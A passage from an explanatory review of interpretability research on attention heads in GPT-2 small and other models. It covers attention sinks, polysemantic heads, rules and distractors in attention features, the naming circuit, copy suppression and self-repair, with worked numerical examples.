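*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task where such cancellation is impossible. A single head must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors, which have random contents, at a trigger and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that as the head's worst error approaches zero, its attention to BOS at all non-trigger positions must, with high probability, approach 1. If the head gave a noticeable share of its attention to ordinary tokens at those positions, it could output zero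 only by making their contributions tiny, but the average at the trigger depends on those same contributions. BOS has no random content to copy, so training can make its contribution as small as necessary.

The requirement comes from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Ran-Milo also constructs a head without this constraint, using ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. That head solves the task exactly with no attention to BOS. When Guo and colleagues trained their toy model with ReLU attention, it learned both parts of the task and the resting state never formed.

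For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that some layer must put nearly all its attention on BOS at some ordinary position, so the theorem doesn't imply that head 1.4 in particular had to do so. A model can also use a second head to cancel an unwanted output instead of attending to BOS, as in the toy model with one prediction and one cancellation.

Similar dormant states occur in much larger models. Guo and colleagues describe a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but dormant on Wikipedia text, where it attends to the first token. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. Ran-Milo cites earlier work on a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS. One kind of text or token activates each of these heads, while head 1.4 has several active states as well as a dormant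 one.

Guo and colleagues ended a short text with each of 128 tokens and found that the first token's score in OLMo-7B stayed nearly the same. This fits the idea of a fixed threshold, though they looked at only one layer and one text. OLMo has no BOS token, so whatever token comes first serves the same role.

A head that puts much of its attention on BOS can still matter. In the docstring circuit, head 1.4 uses the share of head 0.4's attention that goes to BOS to determine which argument came later. Even if attending to BOS adds nothing to a head's output, more attention on BOS shrinks what the head writes from other tokens, and later heads can respond to the difference.

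### A survey of the heads in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Janiak found head 1.4 because it played two roles in a circuit they were already studying, so it may not be typical. The broadest evidence comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), which examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Interpretability researchers often study this OpenAI model, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

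They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, joined end to end. A feature's direction in this long vector has one stretch per head, $d_1$ to $d_{12}$. The length of a stretch indicates how strongly that head contributes to the feature, so head $k$'s share is

$$\frac{\lVert d_k\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

If all heads contributed equally, each would have a share of about 8%. For every head, Kissane and colleagues picked the ten features with the largest shares and examined them by hand, looking at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it made more likely.

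In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. For example, head 6.9 had ten induction features, and head 8.1 seemed to copy prepositions. The other 130 heads (about 90%) had features that looked unrelated, and Kissane and colleagues concluded that these heads perform at least two different tasks.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed this for one head without using the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They wrote test prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one by one. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

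The estimate of "at least 90%" is less certain than that one example. Ten features are a small sample, and a head with one prominent role and several minor ones could easily appear to have only one, so Kissane and colleagues treat the 14 heads only as candidates for having a single role. If some of them have more than one, the true proportion of polysemantic heads would be higher than 90%.

Other errors would inflate the count of polysemantic heads. Whether features are related is a judgement that depends on how general a description one accepts. In an earlier write-up of the survey, the researchers gave the example of head 5.10, whose features all respond to the topic of the text and raise the logits of words that suit it. They counted it as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but acknowledged that it could equally be a general "context" head. The autoencoder may also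 have learned some misleading features. The body of the paper uses "about 90%", which seems more appropriate than "at least".

The survey also differs from the study of head 1.4 because Kissane and colleagues looked at what heads write and, they say, left the query-key circuit unexplained. A head that always follows the same attention rule could still write unrelated features if it attends to unrelated words. Their count therefore shows that most heads in GPT-2 small contribute to several kinds of prediction, but not that most heads switch between attention rules as head 1.4 does. The count also doesn't cover patterns spread over several heads, because the method selects features that come mostly from one head.

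Heads that seem to have the same role can also behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it specialises in matches of two or more tokens, while head 5.5 also responds to a single matching token. Kissane and colleagues tested this on real text by altering longer matches so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's was still 0.43. A one-token match is apparently too weak to attract much of head 5.1's attention, which may go to BOS instead, though they didn't report where it went.

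## Words that switch a pattern off in GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues catalogued what the heads of GPT-2 small write, but did not explain why the heads attend where they do. In October 2025, Friedman and colleagues connected the two in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, which describes a head's output features by rules about which earlier words activate them. They also measured how often one word stops another word's rule from working.

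### Two scores for each input feature

The method uses one SAE on each side of a head. On the input side, an SAE rewrites the residual-stream vector at position $j$ as a sum of feature directions $d_k$, each multiplied by its activation $f_k(x_j)$. On the output side, another SAE reads the head's weighted sum of value vectors. Whether an output feature is active depends on how far this sum points along a direction $u$, which the SAE uses to detect the feature. Substituting the input features into the weighted sum gives

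$$u\cdot y_i \approx \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\sum_k f_k(x_j)\,\bigl(u\cdot W_V d_k\bigr)$$

where $y_i$ is the weighted sum at the current position. The factor in brackets is the value score of input feature $k$. It gives the push on the output feature from full attention to a token on which $k$ has an activation of 1.

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ depend on scores that split up in a similar way:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_q\sum_k f_q(x_i)\,f_k(x_j)\,\bigl(W_Q d_q\bigr)\cdot\bigl(W_K d_k\bigr)$$

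Here $q$ runs over the features of the current token and $k$ over those of the earlier one. The product of $W_Q d_q$ and $W_K d_k$ is the attention score of that pair of features, without the usual division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Ge, Zhu and colleagues had already split attention scores into feature pairs like this in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). Friedman's team combined these pair scores with value scores to get rules.

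One example is a feature at the word "speak" that makes "English" more likely if the text has mentioned Canada, but not if it has also mentioned Montreal, where most people speak French. Suppose that "Canada" has an attention score of 3 and would raise the feature's activation by 4 if it got all the attention, and that five other words have scores of 0 and no effect on the feature. "Canada" then gets 80% of the attention and contributes 3.2. If the text also includes "Montreal", with a score of 6 and no direct effect on the feature, the share of attention on "Canada" falls to 5% and its contribution falls to 0.2.

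The two scores define three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Attention score | Value score | When the feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram: "Canada ... speak" | high | positive | the earlier word is present |
| Absence: no "Montreal" | higher than that of "Canada" | zero or negative | the distractor is missing |
| Counting | similar for many tokens | positive for some, zero or negative for others | one word is frequent enough |

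A skip-gram rule is the skip-trigram from the one-layer models, written with features instead of tokens and an output feature instead of a next token. The absence rule has no separate entry in the weights. It results from comparing two attention scores, which Olah likens to one protein blocking another.

### Finding the rules in every head

Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 features on each of the 144 heads, using 2 billion tokens of web text. For the input side, they used an existing residual-stream SAE with 24,576 features. They then ran 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens through the model and sampled 100 output features per head, leaving out any active in fewer than 150 sequences.

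Each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. The search covered only the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. The resulting 10,000 pairs were ranked in two ways. The weight-based ranking orders pairs by their attention score multiplied by the key's value score. It needs no text, but it can favour pairs that rarely occur together.

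The gradient-based ranking measures, on real text, how much the output feature would change if the pair contributed slightly more to the attention score. Write $v_j$ for the push that position $j$ would give the output feature at full attention, and $\bar v$ for the attention-weighted average of these pushes. Raising the score of position $j$ changes the feature's input at the rate

$$a_{ij}\,(v_j-\bar v)$$

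This takes competition into account, but when a token already has nearly all the attention, $\bar v$ is almost equal to $v_j$, so the rate is close to zero. The ranking can therefore underrate a pair that dominates the attention.

Neither ranking is likely to find a distractor, because the candidate keys are those that increase the output feature the most. A word like "Montreal", which takes attention but contributes nothing to that feature, isn't among them, so finding absence rules requires a separate search.

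To test the skip-gram rules, the researchers collected, for each feature, the 150 sequences on which it was most active and 150 random ones on which it was inactive. They used a third of each group for testing and checked one position per sequence. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, recall is the share of actual activations that the rules predict, and F1 combines the two. The researchers report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well.

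This test is unlikely to detect the errors that come from ignoring absence rules. Suppose one position in a thousand matches a feature's pattern, and a distractor silences the feature in a tenth of those cases. The chance that 50 random inactive positions include any such case is about 0.5%. The skip-gram rules would almost always get perfect precision in the test, even though a tenth of their predictions on ordinary text would be wrong. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours recall over precision, because random inputs seldom resemble the active ones.

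A harder test of a description is to run it in place of the component it describes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for attention patterns in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They gave a language model a summary of each head's strongest attention weights on simple stories and had it write Python programs that predict the weights from the text. In GPT-2 small, the best program for each head overlapped with the real weights by 69% on average. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three models with programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average.

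A program can score well on overlap and still fail to capture the competition between words. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, a program that always puts 100% there has an overlap of 0.9/1.1, or 82%, without describing any of the head's other patterns. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the heads with the best-fitting programs are largely ones that put most of their attention on such a token and contribute little.

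### How common distractors are

To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues began with the query and key that have the highest product of attention score and value score. They counted another key feature as a distractor if it had a higher attention score from the same query and a negative value score. (Their appendix prints the second condition for the original key, but that must be a slip, since the original key is supposed to activate the feature.)

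The paper's abstract says that over a fourth of output features in the first layer have a distractor, while other passages say over a third and a majority. These figures may refer to different layers, because the appendix reports that distractors become more common in higher layers. But the appendix shows the shares by layer only in a chart and doesn't reconcile the three figures. The abstract's figure is the safest, and it applies only to the first layer.

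These figures describe what the weights make possible. With 24,576 input features, some key may well satisfy both conditions without ever appearing in the same text as the query. How often the words occur together is a better guide to the effect on ordinary text. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average.

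Texts with and without the distractor can differ in other ways, so the researchers also inserted it themselves. They limited this test to the first layer, where they could use embeddings alone to find the word that most strongly activates the distractor feature. They put one to four copies of this word in front of texts that contained the pattern. The more copies they added, the less active the pattern's feature became.

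The paper describes no control with neutral words. Any extra word adds to the softmax denominator, so some decline is likely through dilution alone. Suppose the key has a score of 3, twenty neutral words have scores of 0, and the distractor has a score of 4:

| Words added | Weight on the key, neutral words | Weight on the key, distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
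| 4 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Both columns fall as words are added, so a downward trend doesn't prove that the distractor has a special effect. The size of the drop is more informative, but only when compared with the drop in the neutral column.

Adding words at the front also shifts every later word, which changes the position embedding GPT-2 small adds to each token. The inserted word may also end up at the start of the text. Hayes and colleagues found that programs attending mainly to the first token dominate GPT-2 small's early layers, so a word placed there might draw attention whatever it is. Replacing a neutral word in the middle of the text with the distractor would keep the length and positions fixed.

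Even so, choosing the first layer has an advantage, because no earlier head could have reacted to the distractor and lowered the key's score. Apart from the shift in positions, the distractor can lower the feature only by taking attention or by writing against the feature. The web-address example suggests that taking attention can have a much larger effect.

### Web addresses and "twitter"

One feature of head 0 in the first layer is active at the "com" that ends a web address. Its main skip-gram rule is "://" followed later by "com". The feature is active on a link to a CNBC video page but not on a link to Twitter. For "com" as the query, Friedman and colleagues give these scores:

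| Earlier token | Attention score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The two attention scores look almost the same, and used directly in a softmax they would split the attention nearly evenly. But they are scores for features with activations of 1, and the model multiplies them by the actual activations of both the query feature and the key feature. The paper doesn't give those activations for this example. If all three features had the same activation and no other tokens competed, the division by $\sqrt{64}=8$ would lead to these results:

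| Activation of each feature | Lead of "twitter" in attention score | Weight on "://" | Push on the feature, compared with "://" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 40 | 3.6 | 0.03 | slightly negative |

The feature weakens almost entirely because "://" receives less attention. Even if "twitter" received all the attention, it would subtract only 6% of what "://" would add.

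A partial loss may be enough to switch the feature off. An SAE usually adds a learned bias before it sets negative values to zero. If that bias were minus 30% of the normal push, the feature would be off in the last two rows, even though "://" still gets over a quarter of the attention in one of them.

Friedman and colleagues compare the result to feature splitting, since the feature seems to represent all web addresses except those that contain "twitter". Under their explanation, the exception could be wider, because "twitter" could take attention wherever it appears earlier in the text. The feature might also turn off in a post that mentions "twitter" in one sentence and links to a newspaper in the next. The printed example has the word inside the address, so it doesn't show whether the word has the same effect elsewhere in the text.

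### Why the strongest examples don't reveal the exception

Researchers labelling the web-address feature from its strongest examples would see links to many sites and call it "end of a web address". They would have no reason to suspect an exception for "twitter", because texts containing that word are rarely among the strongest examples.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, describe the same problem in image classifiers. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. For instance, a classifier may be more confident that a dog is an Irish setter if the picture contains no snout typical of another breed. The images that activate such a neuron most therefore contain as little of the concept as possible. They propose searching for inputs that give the neuron its lowest value, measured before the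 activation function turns negative values into zero. They also propose using images from other classes to measure which parts of an image count for or against a class.

These remedies work less well when the suppression comes from blocking. A distractor that takes all the attention and writes nothing brings the feature's input to about zero, as irrelevant text would, so a search for the lowest value would instead find words that write against the feature. Attribution can also miss a distractor. The method Kissane and colleagues use to divide a feature's activation among earlier tokens holds the attention weights fixed. In the table row with activations of 20, it would assign "twitter" a loss of about 4% of the normal push, although adding the word removed 75% of it.

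A more effective method is to start from the proposed description and look for texts where it fails, as Kissane and colleagues did for an induction feature in a two-layer model. The feature predicts "board" when a token that came before "board" earlier in the text appears again, such as "black" after "blackboard". In a million tokens, they found 68 cases that fitted this description but did not activate the feature. They read all 68 and found that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because another token had a stronger induction match. Blocking would produce this result, but the cases alone don't show that the stronger match took the attention.

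Other studies give more general reasons to distrust labels based on top examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the top sentences for many neurons in BERT, an older language model, share a clear pattern within one dataset but a different one in another. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and were little or no help in predicting the neurons' causal effects. These findings concern individual neurons and don't establish how many of the errors come from overlooked absence rules.

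### Features that count

The rules so far apply when a head attends mainly to one token. Counting rules arise when a head spreads its attention over several tokens. Suppose each copy of a word has an attention score 2 lower than BOS, and the head ignores everything else. One copy gets 12% of the attention, two copies together get 21%, four get 35% and eight get 52%. If the output feature needs more than 30% to turn on, it turns on at the fourth copy.

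Friedman and colleagues found a feature in head 10 of the first layer that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. But an ordinary skip-gram feature also becomes more active when its key repeats, because the copies together take a larger share of the attention. To show that the feature counts in the stricter sense, one would have to find that it stays off until the word has appeared a certain number of times. The researchers present only a few examples and don't estimate how common counting rules are.

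A counting rule can also compare two words. If the words have equal attention scores and opposite value scores, the head computes the difference between their counts, divided by the number of tokens that share its attention. Ge and colleagues traced something similar in the second layer of GPT-2 small, in a feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature supplies 103% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the "2", before any bracket has closed. At the "3", after the inner bracket has closed, it supplies 314%, so negative contributions must cancel about two-thirds of it. Most of this suppression comes from a closing-bracket feature, through the same head that carries the opening-bracket feature's contribution.

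The closing bracket lowers a feature by making a large negative contribution, while "twitter" does so by drawing attention away from other tokens and contributing almost nothing itself. The criterion for a distractor accepts any negative value score, however small, so the reported share of features with distractors probably includes both kinds. Reporting how negative the value scores are would help separate them.

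### What the rules leave out

Each rule uses one feature per token, but an attention score sums over many pairs of features. Friedman and colleagues give the example of "If" and "then", where the word features might raise the score while the position features lower it when "If" is far back in the text. A rule that mentions only the two words would then hold only at short distances.

They also assume that the feature that draws attention is the one that affects the output, but these could be different features of the same word. For example, a head might attend to a name because it begins with a capital letter and then copy the name's identity. The capital-letter feature would have a high attention score and a value score near zero, while the identity feature would have a high value score and an attention score near zero. A search that starts from the highest value scores would find the identity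 feature but miss the capital-letter feature that drew the attention.

The input SAE's features may not be the best for describing attention either. The researchers suggest training SAEs on queries and keys, or choosing the input and output features together to make the rules shorter. The QK attributions in the Transformer Circuits Thread explain attention through feature pairs on individual prompts rather than through general rules.

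Training a separate SAE for each head makes it clear which softmax a distractor competes in. But such an SAE can't represent a feature that several heads produce together, so Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on all the heads of a layer at once. A distractor might suppress one head's part of a shared feature while another head, with its own softmax, keeps the feature active. Friedman and colleagues leave how single-head features combine to future work.

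## Heads in GPT-2 small whose job is to suppress

A distractor such as "twitter" weakens a pattern as a side effect of the softmax, but GPT-2 small also has heads whose main function is to suppress. A Redwood Research team that included Shlegeris came across them while studying the naming task that Adhikari later simplified. In the original task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses for the full sentence.

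### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching. For each connection, they patched in activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names and measured how far Mary's lead over John fell. The first target was the logits, the next was the queries of the heads they had just found, and so on. Read forwards, the circuit works like this:

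1. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Two induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", with the help of previous-token heads. Both groups write information about where the first "John" is.
2. At the final "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and bring this information to the last position. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
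3. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, attend from "to" to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and raise its logit.
4. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, which lowers the attention score of "John". To do this, they need information from the duplicate-token and induction heads, which don't suppress anything themselves. The S-inhibition heads' effect is also a form of blocking, because without them both mentions of "John" would act as distractors inside the name movers. The negative name movers reduce the answer's logit through their output, without changing the name movers' attention scores.

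Suppose "Mary" and each of the two "John" tokens have an attention score of 4 in a name mover head, the exponentials of all other scores add up to 20, and full attention to a name raises its logit by 10. "Mary" then gets 30% of the attention and the two Johns together get 59%, so the head raises John's logit by 5.9 and Mary's by 3.0. If the S-inhibition heads lower both Johns' scores by 3, "Mary" gets 68% of the attention and the Johns get 7%. The head now raises Mary's logit by 6.8 and John's by 0.7, although its output-value circuit still copies every name equally well.

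The patching results agree with this account. When Wang and colleagues patched the effect of all four S-inhibition heads on the name movers' queries, attention to the first "John" rose and attention to "Mary" fell. This shows that the S-inhibition heads control the balance between the names, but not whether they lower John's score or raise Mary's. The attention weight on a third token, such as BOS, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

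The S-inhibition heads send two signals, a token signal for the name to avoid and a position signal for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them using sentences in which one signal was reversed, and found that the position signal matters more. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that the logit difference is best predicted by 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the token signal. If each signal counts as +1 when it is right and −1 when it is reversed, this formula predicts that Mary's logit is 3.3 higher than John's when both signals are right and 1.3 lower when only the position signal is reversed.

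To check what the last heads write, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors at name tokens by each head's output-value matrix and looked at the resulting logits. For each of the three name movers, the input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the matrix, the figure was 98% for the negative name movers and 12% for an average head.

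### How complete the circuit is

With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, Mary's lead was still 87% of its normal size. The circuit and the full model should also behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst sets found some where the two leads differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original lead. Wang and colleagues could seldom interpret these sets. They also left the MLPs out of their analysis, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

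The circuit helped Wang and colleagues find sentences that mislead the model. If the model picks the name that hasn't been repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" cut Mary's average lead over John to 1.23, and the model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time. An extra mention of John instead left the error rate at 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

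### Copy suppression

Heads that lower the right answer's logit are hard to explain from the naming task alone. Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general rule. If earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and head 10.7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

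In the naming task, the name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The same rule is harmful here but helpful in the proverb. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that head 10.7 improved the most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. About 80% of the sample fitted the rule, meaning that a token was among the ten strongest predictions at the head's input, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten whose logits it lowered the most.

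The weights give further evidence. To test the query-key circuit, McDougall and colleagues used the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query and every vocabulary token's vector after the first MLP as the keys. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token had the highest attention score. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that matches identical tokens might pass this test too. As a control, they replaced the prediction in the query with the current token's own vector. The match was much weaker, so the head responds mainly to what the model is about to predict.

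Calculations on the output-value circuit show how full attention to each token would change every logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. On real text, the same was true in 78.24% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

### The ablation behind the 76.9%

To find out how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They did this in two steps:

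- From each token's contribution, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit.
- They kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with their averages.

They then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The share explained is

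$$1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{rule only}}}{\bar D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where $\bar D_{\text{head removed}}$ is the average divergence after replacing the head's whole direct output with its average. If removing the head moved the probabilities by 0.100 and keeping only the rule moved them by 0.023, the rule would explain 77%. The actual figure was 76.9%. The first cut alone left 81.1% of the effect and the second alone left 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where head 10.7 mattered most, the rule explained 88.1%.

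This is an unusually full account of one head, but the 76.9% doesn't measure how well it explains the size of the head's attention weights. The tokens that survive the second cut keep the weights the model gave them, whether the head attends to "love" with a weight of 0.6 or 0.2. A stricter version, which also rebuilt the queries from the directions of predicted tokens, recovered less of the effect. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

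They don't know why training produces such heads either. One theory is that the heads limit overconfidence. Raising a prediction from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.1 if the prediction is right, but raises it by 2.3 if it is wrong, because the other words have a tenth as much probability left. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, though McDougall and colleagues warn that this could be incidental. Another theory is that the heads correct naive copying by earlier layers. That can't be the general explanation, because *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and can't read its output. In those models, it only slightly adjusts what the copying head does.

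### When an ablation sets off a repair

Wang and colleagues were particularly surprised that Mary's lead fell by only 5% when they removed all three name movers at once. Other heads took over. They named the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these behaved much like name movers, while others copied both names or mostly John.

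Copy suppression accounts for another part of the compensation. Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the name movers predict it, so without that prediction the head has less to suppress. In a simplified example, the copying heads put the logit for "Mary" 6 ahead of the logit for "John", and the other heads add 1 to that lead. The suppressing head's attention score for "Mary" equals the total lead so far, its score for BOS is 5, and full attention to "Mary" lowers the logit for "Mary" by 4. The example ignores all other tokens.

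| | Copying heads | Other heads | Backup heads | Suppressing head's weight on "Mary" | Suppression | Mary's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | +6 | +1 | 0 | 0.88 | −3.52 | 3.48 |
| Copying heads removed, suppression frozen | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.88 | −3.52 | −2.52 |
| Copying heads removed, suppression responds | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| Backup heads respond too | 0 | +1 | +2 | 0.12 | −0.48 | 2.52 |

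The copying heads contribute 6 directly to the logits, but ablating them lowers the lead by less than 1 when everything downstream can respond. With the suppressing head frozen, ablating them lowers the lead by the full 6.

McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's share of the repair as its change in contribution divided by the total change. In the example, the suppressing head's share is about 60%. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 had a combined share of 39%. These two heads also compensate for each other. Removing head 10.7 leaves more of the predicted token for head 11.10 to suppress.

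When the name movers predict "Mary", backup heads attend to that name less, whereas negative heads attend to it more. The name movers thus inhibit the backup heads by lowering their attention, much as the S-inhibition heads do to the name movers. The signal is harder to identify, though. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that raises Mary's logit from the name movers' output, the contributions of most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond to something else in that output.

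Some repair involves no other head. The final layer normalisation divides the residual-stream vector by its size, so if removing a head makes that divisor 10% smaller, everything that remains grows by 11%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Pythia models run attention and MLP in parallel, so only the normalisation can compensate for removing a head in the last layer. Removing head 11.10 from that layer still caused some repair.

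Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that whole layers compensate for each other in a similar way in models trained without dropout, so self-repair does not always require it.

### A memorised fact against the prompt

The same heads appear when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of them, the model favoured the answer in the prompt (here "Google") over the memorised one ("Apple").

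The heads that favoured "Google" most strongly included the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured "Apple" and accounted for 70% of all the opposition to the prompt's answer. Both did this by attending mainly to "Google" and lowering its logit by about 1, as copy suppression predicts, rather than by recalling the fact. Removing the two heads cut factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

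Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight on the prompt's answer by 5 in both heads, and factual answers rose to about 50%. They made the change after the softmax, so a weight of 0.4 would become 2.0, which no unmodified head could produce. The experiment shows that amplifying the heads' output enough can change which answer the model gives, but not that the heads could cause this change by attending more to "Google".

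Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and confirmed its main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. They also found problems with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model knew, but GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts without the contradiction. More than half of the prompts concerned cars or computers, and many product names in those categories, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", contain the answer, so the model could have copied a "memorised" answer from the prompt. Boosting the heads made factual answers dominant in those categories and in internet and telecoms, but the contradictory answer still usually won in the others.

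Rewording the prompt mattered about as much as boosting the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the repeated sentence into a question, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time without any intervention. Boosting the two heads then cut the prompt's answer from 2,171 cases to 175 but added only 593 factual answers. In about 1,400 cases, the model now gave a third answer. This is strong evidence that the heads suppress "Google" without promoting "Apple".

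*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises a further objection to calling them factual heads. If they suppress copying in general, they should also suppress "Apple" when the prompt correctly says that Apple developed the iPhone. McDougall's rule predicts the same, since it doesn't depend on whether the prompt is true.

With this method, Dotsinski and colleagues found no comparable pair of heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, or switching off the one that most favoured the prompt, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. They can't tell whether the work is spread across more heads in this model or whether their way of reading logits from intermediate layers misses the relevant heads.

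### Whether the circuits recur

McDougall and colleagues repeated the query-key test on every head of GPT-2 medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most suppressed the right answer in the naming task. The team also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding.

The evidence for the rest of the naming circuit is less consistent. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, sorted the heads of three models with about a billion active parameters by where they attend, then removed one group at a time. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the correct name was the model's top prediction:

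| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five heads that attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads matters most in each model. Removing heads can also have an effect that doesn't show up in the top prediction. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left the top prediction almost unchanged but cut the correct name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95.

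These groups don't exactly match Wang's classes. GPT-2 small's name movers and negative name movers both attend to the correct name, so a search by attention would group them together. Such a mixture might explain why removing the group from Pythia seemed to help, although the gain was not far outside the range for removing random heads. Xu also describes OLMo's heads as performing classical S-inhibition by lowering the repeated name's logit. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing the name movers' queries, and Xu's ablations can't show which of these mechanisms OLMo's heads use.

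Xu also reports that "GPT-2 124M" can't do the task, putting the correct name ahead only 57% of the time. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who studied OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Xu's model is the same size but was trained on a different dataset, according to the model list in a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026).

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that destroying 80% of the correct name's lead required removing one head in each of three Qwen2.5 models and two to five heads in three Pythia models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen's architecture, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training. The original leads were small, at 0.29 for Pythia-160M. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, so no other head could have marked the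 repeated name before it. This head may carry information that the whole task depends on. If so, it does not correspond well to any of Wang's classes.

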